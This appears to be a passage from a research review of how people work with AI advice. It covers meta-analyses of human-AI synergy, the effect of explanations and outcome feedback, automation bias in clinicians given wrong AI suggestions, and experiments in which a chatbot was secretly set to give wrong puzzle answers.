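Participants in decision tasks chose among set options or gave a number, while those in creation tasks produced something open-ended, such as a text. The gain on creation tasks isn't statistically significant, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this difference arises because creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that an AI can do as well as a person, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

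That may be right, but 34 comparisons are too few to justify much optimism about drafting, and one of the experiments points the other way. In a 2022 experiment by Lai and colleagues, people edited AI-written summaries of posts. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the unedited AI summaries and 5.8 for summaries people wrote without AI. Editing fixed most of the drafts' shortcomings, but people still did better writing from scratch. The editors may have anchored on the draft, or they may have stopped once the text was good enough, which would be a sensible way to save time.

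The summary experiment was one of only three that divided the work in advance. In another, physical therapists gave the AI feedback on particular features of a patient's case, and the AI then produced the assessment. These assessments were right 93% of the time, against 87% for the AI without the therapists' input and 75% for the therapists alone. In the third, a model classified the images for which its confidence was higher than a person's predicted confidence, and a person classified the rest. Together they reached 84% accuracy, against 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. Both arrangements worked well, but they are alternatives to filtering, in which a person reviews the AI's suggestion and makes the final decision on every case.

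The breakdown by type of answer looks bad for some common uses of suggestion-only AI, since whether to release a defendant or recall a patient is a yes-or-no decision. But the yes-or-no experiments may also have differed from the others in many other ways, including how much better the AI was than the people. Results varied enormously across all the experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues put I², the share of the variation between results that sampling error doesn't explain, at 97.7%. Pairs did worse than their better member on average, but among decision tasks scored by accuracy, they beat it in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%) and fell short in the other 175.

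Experts and other participants had the same average synergy, −0.23. Synergy measures only how much better the pair does than the person or the AI alone, whichever scores higher. Experts usually score higher unaided, so the equal averages don't mean that expertise is useless for catching errors.

### Explanations

Developers often add explanations, hoping users will notice when the AI's reasoning is poor. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to synergy. They suggest that researchers might spend less effort on both.

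Haag (2026) studied explanations more directly in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles, all with right-or-wrong answers. People who received suggestions with explanations did better than people with no AI by g = 0.52. Most of that gain seems to have come from the suggestions. In an analysis of about 7,700 participants, explanations added only 0.09 over suggestions alone, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16.

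This small effect is even smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias. Haag rated each study for this risk, which can come from poor random assignment or selective reporting, for example. The average benefit was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

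The type of explanation made no significant difference either. Haag compared explanations that show which inputs counted most towards the answer (0.11), similar past cases (0.07), and small changes to the case that would have changed the answer (−0.02). Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form fits the task, so the same type can be useful in one experiment and distracting in another. This is plausible and would explain some of the conflicting results, but the meta-analysis doesn't test it.

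Explanations can change how well people filter out an AI's errors even when their average effect on accuracy is near zero. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, and people accept 85% of its right suggestions and 50% of its wrong ones. Explanations then make the AI more persuasive, so people accept 88% of the right suggestions and 57% of the wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions, overall accuracy rises from 78% to 79%. If the standard deviation among participants is 10 points, that gain is a g of 0.10, about what Haag found, even though people accept more of the AI's errors. An explanation that exposed errors could produce the same small gain. Haag compared studies on accuracy alone, which doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

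Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with nearly 20,000 participants in total. They report that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users, but are often not enough to make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. Very technical or very simple explanations may strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Putting more effort into verifying recommendations did make people less complacent about wrong ones.

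### Learning from outcomes

People in these experiments may have filtered badly because they had no chance to learn how. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (a separate paper from *Beyond AI advice*), Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recorded what opportunities participants had to learn in all 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or outcome feedback. Participants received outcome feedback in only 10 of the 74 papers, which supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons.

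Synergy averaged −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a gap between them is weak. The gap was larger when participants also saw explanations. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31 (interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, it was +0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, feedback seemed to make no difference.

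Berger and colleagues infer, plausibly, that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. Someone checking hotel reviews, for example, might use an AI that keeps flagging them as fake for using the word "luxury". If she learns each time whether the review really was fake, she can work out that this is a poor reason and discount it. Otherwise she can only judge the reason by how convincing it sounds.

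But the evidence is thin. The +0.30 rests on 24 comparisons, which come from only four papers, according to the paper's own list of studies. One of these is the law school test experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which the people and the AI were evenly matched and so had more room for synergy than most pairs do. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the features that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, one at a time, and the effects kept the same direction in all 12 versions. Still, none of the papers experimentally varied whether participants received feedback, so the finding is a correlation between studies, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. They also count 172 comparisons with explanations where Vaccaro and colleagues count 142, so the two analyses may have grouped the experiments differently.

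Feedback could also improve synergy without improving filtering. In three datasets that recorded answers case by case, Berger and colleagues found that participants gradually aligned themselves with a better-performing AI, provided that they had informative signals to learn from. But copying a better AI would only bring synergy up to zero. Synergy above zero requires people to pick out cases in which the AI is wrong, so the evidence that feedback improves filtering depends largely on whether the +0.30 is real.

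Workplaces may not offer the same opportunity to learn. Feedback teaches people most when it is accurate and prompt, but a radiologist may hear about a missed tumour a year later or never. A judge who detains a defendant doesn't find out whether the defendant would have returned for the hearing.

### Reviews in medicine

Medical reviews broadly agree with Vaccaro and colleagues that AI helps the people who use it. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of papers published up to November 2022, found that AI assistance helped clinicians at every level of experience. Those with the least dermatology experience may have benefited most.

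A large benefit for novices doesn't show that they told the AI's good advice from its bad, because they could also get it by copying everything the AI suggests. A student who is right 60% of the time gains 20 percentage points by copying an AI that is right 80% of the time, while a specialist who is already right 80% of the time gains nothing.

The result for cancer imaging is less clear. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies of clinicians' readings with and without AI. Sensitivity, the share of actual cancers that clinicians found, was 66% without AI and 79% with it. Specificity, the share of patients without cancer whom they correctly cleared, rose from 82% to 87%. For 1,000 patients of whom 100 have cancer, this would mean 13 more cancers found and 45 fewer false alarms. Those would be large improvements for a hospital,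 but the overall difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear average gain across all fields.

These augmentation results compare clinicians with and without AI, so they don't show whether the clinicians improved on the AI, or how they did on the cases it got wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review (one that maps the research on a subject), covers 57 studies. In 10 of them, researchers described overreliance or related biases, with clinicians sometimes accepting incorrect recommendations. But in other studies, clinicians dismissed alerts, were reluctant to use the system, or lost a good deal of trust in it after seeing it make a mistake, even when it was performing about as well as expected.

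Researchers reported overreliance in 10 of the 57 studies, but this doesn't show how often it occurs, because studies that didn't separate right from wrong advice could hardly have found it. The 35 studies reviewed by Romeo and Conti over-represent the problem, because the review only included studies that focused on automation bias or overreliance. They are evidence of what makes automation bias worse, but not of how common it is.

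### Laboratory tasks and rare errors

All 370 comparisons in Vaccaro and colleagues' data came from laboratory or online experiments in which participants had no second task. Heavy workload makes automation bias more likely, so a busy radiologist may check suggestions less carefully than the participants did. But she also has years of training and a patient to worry about, while many participants were online workers, and in 88 of the comparisons they had no performance incentive. It is hard to tell which of these differences matters more, so the laboratory average could be too high or too low for real workplaces.

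Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, review recent studies of reliance and similarly argue that research on human-computer interaction largely neglects to reproduce realistic decisions. They also find that users have to engage with advice to rely on it well, and that this takes effort. If so, engaging is unusually easy in an experiment where people have nothing else to do.

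One of the paper's referees raised a more basic objection, published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that institutions that insist on human involvement in high-stakes decisions do so to guard against rare failures, not to raise average performance, and that in software even a 0.1% error rate can be crippling. On this view, human involvement serves its purpose if it prevents the occasional disaster, even if it slightly lowers average performance.

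Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point. They added a passage recommending measures that weight errors by how serious they are, and they argued that augmentation is also an appropriate measure in such settings. That argument is weak, because augmentation is an average too. Another referee had remarked that Google and Word are also strong tools that improve a weaker user's performance.

Experiments of this size could hardly have shown how often people stop an AI's rare, disastrous errors anyway. If an AI makes such an error once in 1,000 cases, a study in which 100 participants each see 30 cases would include about three, far too few for a reliable estimate. To measure this, researchers have to insert such errors deliberately.

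### Newer AI systems

Most of the AI in these experiments is old. The search ended in June 2023, and 107 of the 370 comparisons used "shallow" models, which are simpler than the deep neural networks behind current systems. In another 65, the researchers simulated the AI. Synergy was −0.59 with shallow models and −0.02 with deep ones. It also rose by year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 to +0.11 in 2023, though the last figure isn't distinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues saw potential signs of progress in this rise but noted that AI had improved much faster.

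The same team's newer results don't support that hope. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis designed to update itself, found a synergy of −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. Augmentation was 0.53, close to the earlier 0.64, even though the earlier experiments had mostly involved traditional rather than generative AI. Synergy fell from −0.23 to −0.35, as one would expect if AI systems are getting better and people keep overriding them, but the two intervals overlap so much that the drop may be due to chance.

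The two figures also rest on very different amounts of evidence. The augmentation estimate draws on 1,955 comparisons, but researchers also tested the AI on its own in only 171 of them (9%). The other 91% can show whether people improved with the AI's help, but not whether they would have done even better by accepting everything it suggested.

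## Experiments that gave clinicians wrong suggestions

In a planted-error experiment, researchers make some of an AI's suggestions wrong on purpose to see what people do with them. They collect cases whose right answers they already know, such as old mammograms from patients with a settled diagnosis, and choose which cases will get a wrong suggestion and what it will be. They then present all the suggestions as an AI's, without telling participants which are wrong, and compare participants' accuracy on the wrongly advised cases to some other figure.

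The measured harm from wrong advice depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 60% of cases correctly alone, 85% with right advice and 45% with wrong advice. A study that compares right advice with wrong advice finds a gap of 40 points, but the wrong advice lowered her accuracy by only 15 points from her unaided 60%. The other 25 points are the improvement she would have got from right advice.

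Planting errors also lets researchers separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case. A real AI may err mostly on difficult cases, where people do badly whatever it suggests. Researchers who choose the errors can give one doctor right advice and another doctor wrong advice about the same patient.

### Mammograms with the wrong category

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to one of the usual categories. Each mammogram came with a category suggested by a purported AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

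| Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestion | Accuracy with wrong suggestion | Accuracy on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have got 28 of the 40 right, or 70%. The inexperienced radiologists scored lower because they overturned about a fifth of the right suggestions and corrected only about a fifth of the wrong ones. The very experienced radiologists overturned nearly as many right suggestions but corrected almost half of the wrong ones, so they scored slightly above 70%.

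The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists is the difference between their accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice, so it doesn't measure how much harm the wrong advice did. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that the researchers acknowledged they hadn't compared either condition with reading without AI. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have picked the exact category for half of the images, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 30 points and right advice raised it by about 30.

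Zero harm is still implausible, because it would require the inexperienced radiologists to be right on only 20% of those images unaided, the same rate as guessing among five options. The share of wrong suggestions that radiologists accepted is also uncertain, because a radiologist could reject the suggested category and then pick another wrong one. That share was at most about 80% for the inexperienced group and at most about 55% for the very experienced group.

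Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In a screening programme, following such a suggestion can mean calling back a healthy woman.

### Cancers that the software missed

A newer mammography study does have an unaided baseline. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report, describes a study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026. The researchers used a commercial program's own mistakes rather than planting errors. Of the 60 cases in the test set, the program missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. Ten readers read the cases without the AI, then again with it six weeks later.

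For the 14 cancers that the program missed, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers to between five and six. The program made readers worse at detecting these cancers, through errors of omission.

When the AI raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases with its help and 21% without it. This is surprising, since a wrong mark should make a reader more suspicious. Low suspicion scores may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, the program marked three places, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on that image without the AI, but only two did with it. Readers may also have become less willing to recall anybody in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. In that case, some of the 32-point drop had little to do with the program missing those particular cancers.

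Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers scrutinised the missed cancers slightly less when the AI was on, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That change seems too small to explain such a large drop in sensitivity. Many readers may have looked at the tumour and decided it wasn't cancer, though an average rate can't show where they looked.

### A chatbot with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from wrong AI suggestions. In the summer of 2025, they ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations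 with errors planted in three of the six cases. Using the recommendations was optional, and all the physicians also had conventional resources.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The statistically adjusted difference in the preprint was 14.0 points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

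These averages include three cases on which both groups saw unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, physicians with the flawed set picked the right first diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, so they probably got most of those cases right despite the advice. The trial had no unaided group, so it is unclear whether they would have done better alone.

Losing the benefit of correct advice could even account for the whole difference. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate trial by Qazi's group in which trained physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one, an adjusted gain of 27.5 points. If correct advice helped as much here, losing it on half of the cases would lower the average by about 14 points even if the wrong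 advice did no harm. The cases were different, so this match may be a coincidence, but it shows how little we can learn about harm from a comparison with error-free advice. The trial also doesn't show whether the training helped, since everyone had received it.

### Answers before and after the advice

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recorded participants' diagnoses before they saw the AI's advice. The 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each viewed three of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm and hand and judged whether there was pathology, such as a fracture. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI and, after that, its yes-or-no diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The wrong suggestions were again the model's own errors. It had performed well in the laboratory but got only 12 of these 21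 examinations right, and it gave one wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points, from 49.2% to 62.6%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points, from 62.3% to 57.5%. Wrong advice lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' accuracy by 4.3. The questions were yes-or-no, so every wrong final answer after wrong advice matched the AI's, making the pass-through rate 42.5%. Accuracy fell by much less than that because most of those answers had been wrong from the start.

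The study is weak evidence about skilled readers, though. Before any advice, participants were right only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and 43% of them took part on a mobile phone. The fall after wrong advice also wasn't among the changes Rainey and colleagues found statistically significant.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave 28 physicians five cases of rare blood diseases each. The physicians diagnosed each case from the admission record, again after seeing the ten diagnoses that ChatGPT-o1 listed as most likely, and a third time after reading its reasoning. The researchers called the model's output "biased" when its list left out the right disease. The odds that a physician's answer failed to improve were about 46 times as high with a biased list as with one that included the right disease,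 and reading the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect.

That figure is weak evidence of harm. The interval around it runs from 6 to 5,868. "Failed to improve" also covers physicians who stayed the same as well as those who got worse, and a list without the right disease was unlikely to improve anyone's answer. Physicians rated the biased outputs as less useful, but only after the researchers had revealed the right diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that anyone noticed the error in time.

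### A hidden suggestion as the baseline

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to separate errors that the AI causes from errors that people would make anyway. Thirteen family physicians in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. An AI assistant listened and produced suggestions every time, but the physician could see them only in consultations chosen at random. The researchers could therefore count how often physicians made the same error as the assistant without having seen its suggestions.

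Physicians submitted a first diagnosis that matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations when they saw the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 when it was hidden. After adjustment the rates were 55.8% and 38.8%, so about two-thirds of the matching errors would probably have happened without the AI. The 17-point difference has an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, which is compatible with no effect or a very large one.

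The physicians themselves may have caused some of the overlap. The assistant's only input was the conversation, which the physician steered. A physician who suspects the wrong disease and asks only about its symptoms may lead the assistant to the same mistake. Such an assistant is a poor independent check, even if the physician reaches a diagnosis before looking at the screen.

The assistant helped overall, raising the share of consultations in which one of the physician's three diagnoses was right from 62.3% to 74.6%. On the easiest quarter of cases, however, accuracy fell by 7.7 points. One possible reason is that physicians have more right answers to lose on easy cases. Cusacovich and colleagues also defined easy cases as those on which unassisted physicians had done well. Some of those physicians were presumably lucky, and that luck alone would make the assisted group look worse by comparison.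 Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the authors' affiliations.

### Clinicians who reject right advice

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed four experiments in which clinicians judged a case, saw an AI's answer and then judged the case again. They report a total of 330 clinicians, but the groups they describe add up to 314, of whom 274 took part in a single study of endoscopy videos. The AIs, most of them simulated, were right 70% to 80% of the time.

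Automation bias was measured among clinicians who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice. The measure is an odds ratio comparing how often they switched to the wrong answer with how often they kept the right one, so a value of 1 means that both happened equally often. The pooled value was 0.19, meaning that clinicians usually resisted the wrong advice. Self-anchoring was measured among clinicians who started with the wrong answer and then saw right advice, by comparing how often they kept their answer with how often they switched. Its pooled value was 2.00, meaning that they tended to resist the right advice as well.

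Together with the share of answers that people switched, these values imply that in every 100 decisions, clinicians moved from a wrong answer to a right one about five times and from a right answer to a wrong one about twice. They kept a right answer against wrong advice about nine times, and a wrong answer against right advice about ten times. So clinicians who started out right and saw wrong advice kept their answer about four times in five, much like the people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled.

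Rejecting correct advice isn't necessarily a bias. Twelve radiologists who read knee scans showed by far the strongest self-anchoring, at 6.94, and Campagner and colleagues suggest an information campaign to make such users more aware of what the AI can do. But those radiologists were right 79% of the time alone, and the AI 80%. Because the two were almost equally accurate, keeping their own answer when they disagreed with the AI was about as good a policy as switching to the AI's, so trusting it more would have gained them very little.

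All four experiments also required clinicians to give a first answer before seeing the advice, so they probably understate how far people follow advice that is on the screen from the start.

### Trials of unaltered chatbots

An early randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in 2024 found that physicians gained little, if anything, from access to a highly accurate chatbot. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access would have scored about 16 points higher if they had submitted the model's answers.

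Later trials found larger gains, but doctors using AI were still less accurate than the AI alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which Bentegeac and colleagues summarise, two ways of working with an AI raised accuracy from 75% to 82% and 85%, while the AI alone reached 90%. Bentegeac and colleagues asked 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult kidney cases. One of the participants' top three diagnoses was right in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with suggestions from GPT-5, which reached 77.1% alone. The gain was probably larger than in Goh's trial partly because Bentegeac's participants without AI had no other resources to consult, whereas Goh's could use conventional ones.

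Participants with AI in the kidney trial gave an answer before they saw GPT-5's. In 178 cases they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, and they adopted the right diagnosis in only 85 of those. Only one of 69 initially right answers (a reported 1.5%) became wrong after wrong advice. That percentage probably understates how often wrong advice misled participants who were initially right, because the 69 seems to include cases where GPT-5 was right too.

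Before seeing any advice, the AI group was right in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the group that never got advice. This could be chance, or participants may have put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise. If they did put in less effort, studies that compare answers before and after advice overstate how much AI helps. Such studies may also understate harm, because people who don't try hard at first have fewer right answers that wrong advice could change.

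Kidney specialists ignored half of a chatbot's right answers, while radiologists followed most of a program's wrong categories. The reason for the difference isn't obvious. The kidney specialists had committed to an answer first, whereas Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists a suggestion with each mammogram and made the first ten suggestions correct. The tasks also differed, since a mammogram category that is one step too high still looks plausible, but a named disease has to fit many symptoms and test results. Any of these differences might matter, and comparing separate studies can't show which does.

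Sánchez grades the evidence for harm from automation bias as a "signal", a label for findings from single studies or from designs open to confounding. That grade seems fair for the evidence on the size of the effect. The evidence that wrong advice does some harm is stronger, because studies with quite different designs found effects in the same direction.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

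Wrong advice generally harmed experienced clinicians' performance less. Very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many of the AI's wrong categories as inexperienced radiologists did, and students' performance fell about twice as much as that of qualified radiographers. Students reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for qualified staff. In the heart-tracing experiment that Campagner and colleagues analysed, novices who saw advice without an explanation changed about one answer in four, always to match the AI's.

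Less experienced clinicians also gain more when the AI is right, because they change their answers more readily. In the blood disease study, junior doctors and those from other specialties improved significantly with the model's list and caught up with the specialists, who didn't improve significantly. A hospital that introduces AI mainly to support junior doctors is therefore giving it to the clinicians who benefit most from correct suggestions but are also least able to catch errors.

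Experience may protect clinicians by giving them more knowledge or by making them defer less to the AI. Very experienced radiologists would presumably have read more of the 12 images correctly alone, so they could have corrected more of the AI's errors even if they trusted it as much as less experienced radiologists did. Without unaided readings, nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes. By contrast, Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit by years of experience, though their trial was too small to rule one out.

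Experience offered only limited protection. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

### How the designs bias the results

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a good system's would be. It was wrong on 30% of the main set of mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, half of the cases in the Pakistani trial, and 43% of the X-ray examinations. Frequent errors probably make people more wary, so the experiments may understate the pass-through rate for a system that seldom errs. In the X-ray study, average trust fell by 0.7 on a five-point scale after only three examinations. Errors should have less effect on wariness when people don't notice them, and the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram experiment would have had the opposite effect.

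A higher pass-through rate doesn't necessarily mean more wrong decisions in total. If an AI is wrong on 30 of 100 cases and half of those errors end up in clinicians' final decisions, it causes or confirms 15 wrong decisions. An AI that is wrong on two of 100 cases contributes fewer than two, even if nine in ten of its errors end up in the final decisions.

Disease is also far more common in the test sets than in practice. In the mammography study with the unaided baseline, 40 of the 60 cases were cancers, whereas screening found about five or six cancers per 1,000 women in the Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews. A reader who expects cancer in most images has good reason to search unmarked images carefully. In practice, an unmarked image is almost always normal, so experiments probably understate how often readers overlook what the software misses.

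The choice of cases for planted errors may exaggerate harm. If a real AI errs mostly where people err too, its mistakes will turn few of their right answers into wrong ones, whereas a planted error can occur in a case that any competent doctor would have got right. The Spanish consultations support this concern, since physicians who hadn't seen the AI's suggestions often made the same mistakes. The X-ray study doesn't support it, since before seeing any advice, participants did better on examinations that the model got wrong (62%) than on those it got right (49%).

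Simulating the AI could make its influence on clinicians look weaker or stronger than it would be in practice. Participants who suspect a trick will check the suggestions more than they would at work. But a simulated system may lack signs that help people spot a real one's mistakes, such as a low confidence score on a doubtful case. Researchers can also make a wrong suggestion more plausible than a real error would be.

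No patient could be harmed in any of these experiments, which probably raised the pass-through rate, but participants also had no waiting room full of patients, which probably lowered it. Many participants knew that the researchers were studying how they responded to AI, which should have made them more careful. The missing context is a clearer reason to think the experiments exaggerate harm. A radiologist at work can often compare a mammogram with the previous one or ask a colleague, and either might reveal an error that the image alone does not.

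## Experiments with chatbots and AI summaries on the general public

Clinicians can use their training to judge a wrong suggestion, but most people who ask a chatbot a question have no training in the subject. At least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Some experiments on the public use questions with a right answer, so researchers can count how many errors people reject. Others ask questions such as which of three similar companies to invest in, where it is much less clear what would count as rejecting an error.

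### Puzzles with a chatbot that is secretly wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Each person tried seven puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but ten cents seems like the obvious answer.

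Most participants had a chatbot based on GPT-4o beside each puzzle and could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 had the chatbot and solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong. The chatbot therefore raised accuracy by about 25 points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong.

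These averages understate the chatbot's effect on people who used it, because participants opened it on only about half of the puzzles. If an unopened chatbot has no effect, the whole 14-point fall came from the 53% of cases in which people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, and accuracy in those cases fell by about 27 points. By the same reasoning, consulting one that was right raised accuracy by about 46 points, and people who never opened it missed that gain.

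In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who opened the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, the figure was 73.2%. The pooled figure is lower because it includes the second experiment, where acceptance was somewhat lower, and a group in the third that received money and feedback and accepted far fewer wrong answers. In 19.7% of the pooled cases, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle, and in the remaining 7.1% they rejected it and then made a different mistake.

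Both percentages exclude people who didn't open the chatbot. In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot and adopted its answer on about 42% of all the puzzles for which it was set to give a wrong answer. A workplace system that displays its suggestion automatically is closer to the situation behind the 80% figure, though people who chose to consult the chatbot may have been more willing to accept its answers.

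Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But their data don't show how much participants scrutinised the answers. They count every accepted wrong answer as surrender, even if the participant checked it and made a mistake. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the one people are tempted to give on their own. On the estimates above, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong got about 81% of the puzzles wrong, and would have got about 54% wrong without it. So roughly two-thirds of their wrong answers would have been wrong anyway, about the same proportion as among the Spanish family physicians. The remaining third is still a lot of harm, given that using the chatbot was optional.

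Participants didn't seem to notice when the chatbot was wrong. Those who used it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, against 65 for people working alone, although about half of its answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers from it weren't significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately and were about as sure when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. Their confidence would therefore have been little help in deciding which answers to double-check.

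### Money, feedback and a time limit

In the second experiment, about half of the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no time limit. In the third, about half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. Everyone could use the chatbot except on one randomly placed puzzle, which served as the unaided baseline. The middle columns of the table include only puzzles on which the participant opened the chatbot.

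| Group | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| Third, no money or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% |
| Third, money and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% |

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, money and feedback together cut the acceptance of the chatbot's wrong answers by 22 points and slightly raised the acceptance of right ones, as one would expect if people had become better at telling them apart. This result also provides the experimental evidence that the meta-analysis of outcome feedback lacked. However, participants received both or neither, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Feedback may account for most of the effect, because it revealed that the chatbot was often wrong.

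There is no sign, though, that money and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice. Without them, accuracy fell from 42.4% unaided to 30.7% when the chatbot was wrong, or about 12 points. With them, it fell from 64.2% to 45.5%, or about 19 points. The difference between the two drops may be due to chance, because each participant solved only one puzzle unaided. Money and feedback made people much better at the puzzles, so they had more right answers to lose. Better solvers can also see more often that a suggestion is wrong, which may explain some of the extra rejections.

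The time limit lowered unaided accuracy by 14 points but hardly changed how often people accepted wrong answers. Hurried participants accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so they showed no sign of filtering out the wrong ones. Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis reports that time pressure increased surrender, but it compares accepting the wrong answer with rejecting it and then solving the puzzle, and people with 30 seconds solved fewer puzzles even without AI.

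Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to make an error by following it. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to, presumably in part because they could solve more of the puzzles themselves.

It's hard to say how far these results apply outside the puzzles. A chatbot that repeats a person's first hunch gives them no reason to stop and think, whereas a real AI's error will often conflict with what the user expected. This suggests that people would accept real errors less often. On the other hand, the errors in the puzzles were unusually easy to check. If the ball costs ten cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which takes a few seconds to work out. Answers to questions about medicines or tax can rarely be checked that quickly.

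Nobody told participants that the chatbot would be wrong half the time, so, as with the bird photographs, the harm doesn't prove that they reasoned badly.

### Saying "I don't know"

The puzzles required an answer, but many real decisions don't. A clerk can refer a file to a superior, and a doctor can order another test. Saying "I don't know" is the easiest way to stop an AI's error, because the person doesn't have to find the right answer.

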